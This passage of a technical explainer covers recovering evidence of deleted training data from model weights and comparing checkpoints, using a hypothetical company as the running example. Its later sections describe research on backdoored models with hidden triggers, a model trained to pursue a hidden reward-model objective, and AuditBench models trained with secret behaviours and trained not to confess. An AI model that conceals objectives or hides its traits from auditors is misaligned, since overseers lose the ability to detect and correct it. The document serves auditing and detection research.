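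The company has the same difficulty with any type of fraud that appeared only in May, and it also has no sure source of items to test. Thaker and colleagues assume that someone, such as the police, can supply them, but the company would have to hope that some victims had kept the messages they received.

### Estimating the mixture of data

For some purposes it is enough to know the proportions of the training data, such as how much of May's batch was in Spanish. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate such proportions from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

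1. Build a series of pseudo-checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Each is a weighted average, θ = (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_final, and α takes 15 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.
2. At each pseudo-checkpoint, take sample texts from every category and calculate how training on each one would move the weights. Score the text by how far this movement goes in the direction of the final model.
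3. Rescale the scores so that they are comparable across pseudo-checkpoints, and average them within each category.
4. Convert the averages into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

Suppose a model has two weights, which fine-tuning moved from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Training on a refund request would move them by (3, 1), and training on a fraud report would move them by (1, 3). Each example's score is how far it would move the weights in the direction fine-tuning moved them, so the refund request scores 3 and the fraud report scores 1. The fine-tuning data therefore probably contained more refund requests than fraud reports.

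Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on sets of 5,000 examples, choosing the mix of categories in each set. Averaged over four datasets, the best versions of WARP estimated each category's share with a mean absolute error of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Assuming equal shares for all categories gave an error of 15.4 points.

WARP was less reliable than its average errors suggest. Huang and colleagues also estimated the mixtures with a simple membership test, counting how many sample texts from each category seemed to have been in the training data. The test's average errors were larger, at 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, but it was more accurate than WARP on two of the four datasets with each model. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP's error for GPT-2 was 6.4 points, hardly better than the 6.9 from assuming equal shares.

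The pseudo-checkpoints worked better than real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which gave average errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training follows a noisier path. The company would therefore need only checkpoints 3 and 4, from before and after the May update.

It would also need sample texts in every category, and current messages might work if customers still write about the same things. WARP divides all the training data among the categories on the analyst's list, so if an unlisted kind of fraud appeared in May, WARP would count it under the listed categories. The method is also untested on updates as large as the company's, or on models of the size now in use.

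### Finding public text with a similar effect

An analyst can also look for other text that would have changed the model in the same way. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called SELECT. Like WARP, it starts with the weights before and after fine-tuning and interpolates between them.

SELECT searches a large pool of public text. For classification tasks, it first uses the fine-tuned model to label every passage. It then calculates how training on each passage would change the model's last layer, and adds passages to a collection one at a time so that their combined change points from the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. Choosing the passages whose individual changes point most strongly in that direction works badly, because those passages tend to resemble one another.

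In one test, Morris and colleagues tried to replace the training data of a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen by SELECT was 80% accurate. A model trained on 1,000 random passages from the same pool, labelled the same way, was 66% accurate, and the original classifier, trained on 10,000 real examples, was 88% accurate. On film reviews, the accuracies were 64% for SELECT, 55% for random passages and 81% for the original classifier. To choose the best version of each new model, they used a validation set, which an analyst without the original data might not have.

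These substitutes are useful, but they don't show what data the developer used. None of the Wikipedia passages had been in the original training data. SELECT returns the best collection it can find in whatever pool it searches, even if that pool contains none of the original data.

The chosen passages weren't much like the original data either. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between collections of text with a score that is lower for more similar collections. In the news test, the passages chosen by SELECT scored 1.07, random passages scored 1.11, and real training examples scored 0.685.

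The difference in distance to the original data was even smaller in an experiment that fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on web text. The distance was 1.329 for the text SELECT chose and 1.331 for random text. Yet training on SELECT's choices instead of random text lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the original model's 2.0.

The results improved when Morris and colleagues mixed some of the true training data into the pool. So if the company's customers had posted many of their May messages on a public forum, SELECT might pick out some of them. The company still couldn't tell which of the chosen passages came from the training data without other evidence.

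### How training traces fade

All these methods depend on traces in the weights, and later training may weaken those traces. By checkpoint 12, the traces of the May records have been through eight more updates.

Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how quickly their model forgot individual batches of data. The model became much better at predicting a batch immediately after training on it, then lost a good part of that improvement as training continued. As a result, by the end it had almost completely forgotten the test questions they had planted four times.

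Some traces lasted longer. Bordt and Pawelczyk also marked certain texts with random noise, and in the finished model they detected marks from all stages of training more often than chance, though later marks were easier to find. When they inserted an unusual string of tokens 16 times instead of once, the measured privacy risk doubled. A fraudulent message that thousands of customers received in May should therefore leave a stronger trace than a single complaint.

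When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiments with models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the planted test questions generally had a larger effect on larger models. If the company's model is larger than the ones they tested, its traces could be stronger than these experiments suggest.

Zhu and colleagues also present evidence that traces of older training data fade. Their method usually detected fine-tuning data more easily than pretraining data, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting of the older data. But their fine-tuning tests used only 1,000 examples, and the pretraining tests mostly used different models and data, so other explanations are possible. One model's pretraining data were easier to detect (an AUC of 0.87) than one of the two sets of fine-tuning data (0.80).

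None of these experiments followed the same items through a series of monthly updates. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their model in one continuous run on shuffled data, with a learning rate that fell to zero at the end. The company's data change every month, and if the company raises the learning rate again for each update, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, the model will probably forget more. Traces of May's data might therefore fade faster than the marks did. To measure this, the company would need items it can legally keep and test at every checkpoint.

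### Records to make before deletion

The company can't change what it kept from last May, but it can prepare for future deletions. Different records support different conclusions.

| Record | What it can later prove | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by topic and language | The proportions in a batch | Trust in whoever counted |
| Hash of each message | That a particular message was on the list | An identical copy of the message |
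| Canaries | That traces of a batch survive | The canaries, including those left out of training |
| Watermarks | That the model trained on a marked text | The noise, the text and the weights |
| Checkpoints before and after an update | That a change in behaviour arose during the update | An input that shows the change |
| Report by an outside verifier | That the listed records produced a checkpoint | Trust in the verifier |

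The counts are the easiest of these to record, and they would give the proportions that WARP can only estimate. The company could also count how many messages each filter removed, since one of the faults in Cursor's Composer came from discarded examples.

A hash matches only an exact copy of a message, since even an extra comma changes the hash completely. If the customer still has an identical copy of her complaint, the company can hash it and check its list. If she changed a word, or no copy survives, the list is no use to her. Anyone who obtained the list could also hash likely messages, such as "please cancel my order", and look for matches. Including a secret key in the calculation makes this much harder. The company could give a hash of the whole list to an outside party on the day of training, so that it can show later that it hasn't altered the list.

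Canaries are items added to training data so that a model can later be tested for traces of them. The company's staff could write 200 invented messages, which the deletion rule doesn't cover, and toss a coin for each, adding about half to the month's batch. The excluded messages are ideal non-members because only chance separates them from the included ones. If, a year later, 20 of the 100 included messages score above a threshold that only one excluded message passes, the model still holds traces of that batch.

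If two canaries are similar, training on one also changes the model's score for the other, even if the other was left out. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, reduce this interference by choosing canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's. They then adjust the canaries so that their representations are nearly perpendicular. Their method detected more leakage than earlier designs and needed up to 100 times less computation to design the canaries, though they tested it only on small image models.

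The easiest canaries to detect are the least like ordinary messages. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model memorised strings containing rare tokens more easily than strings of random tokens or model-generated text. The company should include some canaries that read like real complaints, or it will overestimate how well its model retains real complaints.

A watermark can be even easier to detect. Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the vectors that represent a text's tokens at the model's input, and saved the noise. To test the finished model, they calculated how its loss on the unmarked text would change if those vectors changed, and checked whether this gradient aligned with the saved noise. For texts that appeared only once, this worked better than canaries made with rare tokens. The tester can compare the result against freshly generated noise, so the test doesn't need similar texts that were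 left out of training. But the calculation requires the text itself, so the company could test a marked complaint only if the customer supplied it.

Saved checkpoints can help date what the model learned. If the model's loss on the customer's complaint drops sharply between checkpoints 3 and 4 but not during other updates, the model probably learned something relevant in May. This comparison also accounts for how easy the complaint is to predict, because it uses the same text throughout. But the drop could come from similar messages from other customers.

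The company could also save a compressed gradient for every record before deleting the text. TracIn uses these gradients to estimate each record's influence, and they can't be computed once the text is gone. Years later, the company might be able to identify which records influenced an answer, though not what those records contained. Gradients can sometimes reveal the text they came from, so the deletion rule might cover them too.

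The strongest evidence of which data a model was trained on comes from repeating part of the training. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way for a developer to prove this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and checks whether each one leads to the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between computers.

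In the company's case, the verifier would have to finish within 30 days, while the records still exist. The verifier could then sign a report stating that the records on the hashed list had produced the new checkpoint. A customer whose copy of her complaint matched a hash on that list would have proof that the company had trained its model on it, even after the company's records were gone.

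## Analysing a model with substitute data

The invented company has lost its May records but still has checkpoints 3 and 4, from before and after the May update. Its engineers can run any text through both and compare the results. They could use substitute data, meaning inputs that stand in for the lost ones, such as this month's messages, public web pages or text the model generates.

### What the weights determine

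A model's predictions depend only on its weights and its input. The training data shaped the weights, but the model doesn't use those data when it runs. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b) from two numbers, a and b. An engineer who reads the weights 2 and −1 can work out the unit's output for any a and b without knowing which training data produced those weights.

The engineer still doesn't know what the unit is for, because the number a might be large for urgent language, invoices, or both. To find out, she has to run messages through the earlier layers and see which ones produce a large value of a. A real unit also takes thousands of inputs, and steps like max(0, …) make the effect of one input depend on the others. Nearly all methods therefore combine the weights with a sample of model inputs, and their conclusions apply only to the kinds of input in that sample.

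The company can run current messages through both checkpoints to find out how checkpoint 4 represents refund requests and whether checkpoint 3 represented them differently. Any difference in the weights arose during the May update. Whether a given difference shows up depends on the messages the engineers choose.

### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

If the company trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint, entry 500 in one dictionary would have no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. To compare checkpoints 3 and 4, the engineers would take five steps:

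1. Run the same substitute text through both checkpoints, and save the two vectors h₃ and h₄ that each token produces at a chosen layer.
2. Encode the two vectors jointly into one list of activations, z = ReLU(E₃h₃ + E₄h₄ + b).
3. Decode the list separately for each checkpoint, ĥ₃ = D₃z + b₃ and ĥ₄ = D₄z + b₄.
4. Train all the matrices and offsets to minimise ‖h₃ − ĥ₃‖² + ‖h₄ − ĥ₄‖² + λΣzᵢ(‖d₃ᵢ‖ + ‖d₄ᵢ‖), where d₃ᵢ and d₄ᵢ are entry i's columns in D₃ and D₄.
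5. Compare the lengths of each entry's two columns, Rᵢ = ‖d₄ᵢ‖ / (‖d₃ᵢ‖ + ‖d₄ᵢ‖).

A column's length shows how strongly the entry contributes to that checkpoint's vectors. An R close to 1 means the feature appeared during the update, close to 0 means it vanished, and near 0.5 means it persisted at about the same strength.

Suppose the entry for threats has a column of length 2 at checkpoint 3 and 0.5 at checkpoint 4. Then R is 0.2, so the feature has faded. If the columns are instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), R is 0.5, but the angle between them is 90°, so the feature has rotated. A crosscoder can therefore help distinguish fading from a rotation that a refitted probe could follow.

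The training objective can split one rotated feature into two. When the threat entry in the last example has an activation of 1, its penalty is 2 + 2 = 4 (leaving out λ). The crosscoder could instead use two entries, one with the column (2, 0) at checkpoint 3 and zeros at checkpoint 4, and the other with zeros at checkpoint 3 and (0, 2) at checkpoint 4. Together they reconstruct the vectors equally well, and their total penalty is also 2 + 2 = 4, so the objective doesn't favour the single entry. An engineer looking at the column lengths would conclude that one feature had vanished and a new one had appeared.

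Barez and colleagues report that crosscoders with this kind of penalty have falsely identified features as new. Some researchers now limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their size. In the example, this limit would favour the single entry, because it takes up one place instead of two. False positives may still persist, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating any feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis.

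### Crosscoders on language models during pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models of about a billion parameters each. The models' developers had published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Each crosscoder had 16,384 entries, was trained on 400 million tokens, and compared two or three checkpoints.

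Bayazit and colleagues studied how the models learned to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are". They estimated how much switching off each entry would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared these effects across checkpoints. One Pythia entry responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its effect, as a share of the total across three checkpoints, was 0.02 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. Column lengths alone would not show these effects, because a feature can be present in a model without affecting the answer.

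Pythia's accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50% to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. The features kept changing after that, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Many of the early features responded to particular word pieces, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to grammatical classes, such as prepositions.

The crosscoders for Pythia and OLMo were trained on text from the models' own pretraining data. BLOOM's crosscoder was trained on text from mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, sampled to match the ten most common languages in BLOOM's real corpus. Only the BLOOM case therefore tests substitute data, and its crosscoder found features that people could interpret. Early in training, one feature for main verbs fired only on English. By the last checkpoint, the most important features for different languages overlapped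 more, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

This is encouraging for studying grammar, which appears in nearly every sentence of any corpus, but weaker evidence that substitute data would reveal something rare. To find out what mC4 missed, someone would have to train a second crosscoder on BLOOM's original corpus and compare the two.

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints with this method took 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and comparing three took 12 hours. They expect difficulty with models above 7 billion parameters and many checkpoints, so the company would probably compare its thirteen checkpoints a few at a time.

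### A vision model whose features faded

Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to investigate why a model forgets. They trained an image model on five tasks in turn, repeating the experiment with four random seeds. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After the last task, they trained a crosscoder on the model's vectors from all five stages and followed the five most important features for each task.

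Accuracy on earlier tasks fell as the model learned new ones. The important features didn't crowd together much, but their decoder columns generally shortened after the model moved on to other tasks. Masip and colleagues then tested whether misaligned readers could explain the forgetting. For each task they built a new classifier from the features' current columns, giving each feature the weight it had when the model first learned the task. If the features had only rotated, this should have restored the lost accuracy.

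Performance recovered only on the first task, dogs against trucks, which shared features with the second, cats against cars. It recovered very little on the other tasks, which suggests that fading was the main cause. However, the experiment tried only one way to build a classifier, and one newly fitted to labelled images might have recovered more, because larger classifier weights can compensate for a shorter feature vector. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. When they repeated the experiment with one classifier for all the classes, overlap between features seemed to matter more.

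The crosscoder also exposed possible shortcuts. Several important features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass instead of the objects themselves.

The experiment relied on the full training data from all five tasks. If the crosscoder had been trained only on images from the last task, airplanes and ships, it might have had no entry for what distinguishes a dog from a truck. The experiment supports crosscoders as a way to study forgetting, but it doesn't test them with substitute data.

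### Tracking change with one fixed dictionary

An ordinary SAE can also be used to track a model through training if the same SAE is applied to every checkpoint. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled vectors from a base model and all its later checkpoints, trained one SAE per layer on the pool, and froze the SAEs. Each entry keeps the same direction at every checkpoint, so they can measure change as the difference in an entry's average activation between the first checkpoint and the last.

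The main experiment followed a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Most of the change occurred in about ten entries, and it was larger near the model's output. The entries that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Some entries for the content of the problems became less active.

Du and colleagues then steered the base model by adding the directions of the strengthened entries to its vectors as it ran. Under a strict grader, which required both a correct answer and the right format, the base model's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format. The early training had therefore mostly taught the model to present its answers in a form the grader could read,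 though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

If the threat feature rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a crosscoder can represent it with one entry that has two columns. In a fixed SAE, an entry pointing along the first axis stops activating and one pointing along the second starts, which looks like one feature replacing another. But the fixed SAE is simpler to train and doesn't need a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint.

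Pooling lets the SAE learn entries for features that appear after the first checkpoint, but the SAE may still be out of date once there is a fourteenth. If the company had saved all the checkpoints, it could retrain the SAE each month by running current messages through them again.

### Activation differences after fine-tuning

Some methods for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning need the fine-tuning data. In one that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers train an SAE on the base model, then train it further on the base model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the base data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only at the final stage probably came from the fine-tuning. A company that had deleted the fine-tuning data couldn't complete the stages that use it.

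A simpler method uses unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of web text through a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer vectors from the other's and averaged the differences over all samples.

Like the drift vectors that correct search queries, this average keeps only what the differences have in common. Minder and colleagues interpreted it by inserting it into the model and recording which words the model then predicted, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary requests. One model had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. When steered, it responded to a request for a joke with something like the start of a baking manual.

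They tested the method on 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as giving risky financial advice. An AI agent received the method's results and could send five prompts to the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, an agent identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. With the results but no prompts, the agent succeeded for 82%.

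These traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking on every input. After Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. One unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer succeeded on average. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces.

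The company's monthly batches are in between, because they cover many subjects but all come from small businesses and their customers. The average difference between checkpoints 3 and 4 might reveal that the May records were customer messages, which the company already knows, but it would be unlikely to reveal a rare fraud. If the update moved one message in 10,000 by a distance of 10 and left the rest unchanged, the average would move by only 0.001.

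### Weight differences

The company can subtract the weights themselves without choosing any inputs. Suppose that W₃ and W₄ are the same weight matrix at the two checkpoints. The update added ΔW = W₄ − W₃, so an input u to that layer now produces an extra output of ΔWu. Linear algebra can break this matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along bᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output in the direction aᵢ. If σ₁ is 3, b₁ is (0, 1) and a₁ is (1, 0), the first part adds (6, 0) to the output for an input of (5, 2). The parts with the largest σᵢ are the largest changes the update made to the matrix.

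Zhong and Raghunathan used this decomposition in *Watch the Weights* (2025) because developers often release a model without its training data. They found that the directions with the largest σ corresponded to behaviour the models had acquired in fine-tuning. By monitoring those directions while a model ran, they could also detect when a secret trigger had switched on unsafe behaviour. Computing the directions requires no data, but naming one still requires inputs or some other way to translate it into words.

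Directions alone can also be misleading about how features work together. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which two features in Pythia-160M jointly affect a feature in the next layer. They confirmed 38,125 strong effects by switching off one of the two features. In 88.0% of these cases, neither feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of the feature they affected. Matching features by direction would therefore have missed most of these connections. In a partial check on a larger Gemma model, the figure was 53.6%. The experiment compares layers within one model, so the rate could be quite different when matching features across the company's checkpoints.

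| Method | Inputs it runs on | Does it need data from the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | The same text through every checkpoint | No, though most of the tests above used the original data |
| One fixed SAE | The same text through every checkpoint | No, but the text must activate the features of interest |
| SAE trained further in stages | The base data and the fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Average activation difference | Random web text | No |
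| Weight difference | None to compute it, some to interpret it | No |

### Features that the substitute data never activate

Suppose the May records taught the model to treat any message containing a certain order code as trustworthy. A crosscoder can learn an entry for this only if the code, or something the model represents the same way, appears in the substitute text.

If the trigger appears once in every 10 million tokens, a sample of 500 million tokens contains about 50 instances. If it appears once in every 10 billion, the chance that the sample contains it at all is about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the engineers would need about 30 billion tokens, 75 times as many as Bayazit and colleagues used for each crosscoder.

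Even 50 instances may be too few, because the crosscoder could omit the feature with almost no effect on its average error, just as a refitted SAE can omit rare threats.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of text affects which features an SAE represents well. In 2024 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained some SAEs on general text and others on chat conversations, then compared how well they represented the direction that a chat model uses when it refuses a request. The SAEs trained on chat represented it better, with fewer entries. The company should therefore prefer current customer messages to web pages, even though web pages are far more plentiful.

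Substitute data are more likely to miss a feature if it is very specific. A feature for fraud disguised as an invoice may also respond to phishing emails quoted on public websites, so a web sample could reveal it. A web sample would miss a feature for an arbitrary order code, because public websites contain nothing similar.

The engineers could generate inputs, as in replay. They could have checkpoints 3 and 4 each write a large sample, then run both samples through both checkpoints. They could also use another model to write thousands of varied prompts. But generated text can miss rare material too, so neither approach guarantees that the trigger will appear.

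The weight difference, ΔW, contains the effect of the May records even if no sample activates it, so the engineers can analyse it without first finding the trigger. But they need a way to decide which parts of ΔW matter, because a rare message contributes to few training steps and its effect may be spread among the thousands of small parts that nobody examines.

The company could also wait for the trigger to arrive. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models with planted backdoors, behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular year. MacDiarmid's group fitted the detector to pairs of prompts unrelated to the backdoor. In one pair, both prompts asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the average vectors for the two groups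 of prompts gave a direction that separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99.

The company could fit such a detector without the lost data and run it on every incoming message. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that theirs worked so well because the backdoor changed the model's vectors in an obvious way. A fault that nobody planted might be much harder to detect, and the detector would find it only after a customer had sent a message that triggered it.

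### Blind audits of models with planted traits

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden trait and ask auditors who don't know the trait to find it. This tests the whole investigation, including the choice of inputs. Comparing auditors who have the training data with auditors who don't could also show how much the missing data matter.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is the best-known example. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about this objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it, using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find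 it.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure could be due to the lack of either. The company has full access to the weights but no training data, and none of the teams was in that position. Even if one had been, its result wouldn't have settled the matter, since teams also differ in skill and luck.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of exercise into a larger benchmark. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

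An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
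| Another model writes varied prompts, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used generated inputs, and none needed access to the model's internal vectors. The best tool worked especially well on models trained on invented documents, succeeding in 86.6% of investigations after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. These models had learned to predict documents about their own behaviour, so they would plausibly write similar ones when asked to continue plain text. The company's model also learned by predicting text, so this method is promising for studying the May records.

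SAEs provided little benefit with any type of model. The tool computed their entries on 50 generic prompts, which may never have activated the feature for, say, a secret loyalty. The agent's limitations may also explain the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because it used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis. The result therefore measures only how much SAEs helped this agent.

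AuditBench's results probably differ for several reasons from those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did much better with internal evidence. Minder and colleagues subtracted the base model's vectors, while AuditBench's internal tools examined only the fine-tuned model. For its conversation-trained models, AuditBench also used as many ordinary conversations as examples of the hidden behaviour, and an equal mixture removed most of the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The success rates aren't comparable, because one agent had ten guesses and the other had to write a single description.

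Both experiments were easier than a real audit in that the agents knew each model had something to find, whereas the company doesn't know whether the May update caused any fault. Because the experiments included no unaltered models, the results also can't show how often an agent would report a trait that wasn't there.

Neither experiment gave any agent the training data, so the experiments measure how much certain tools help without the data, but not how much the data would have added. To separate the two, researchers would need four groups of auditors: one with the weights and the data, one with only the weights, one with only the data, and one with neither. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their agent and their models' training data, so other researchers could run that comparison now.
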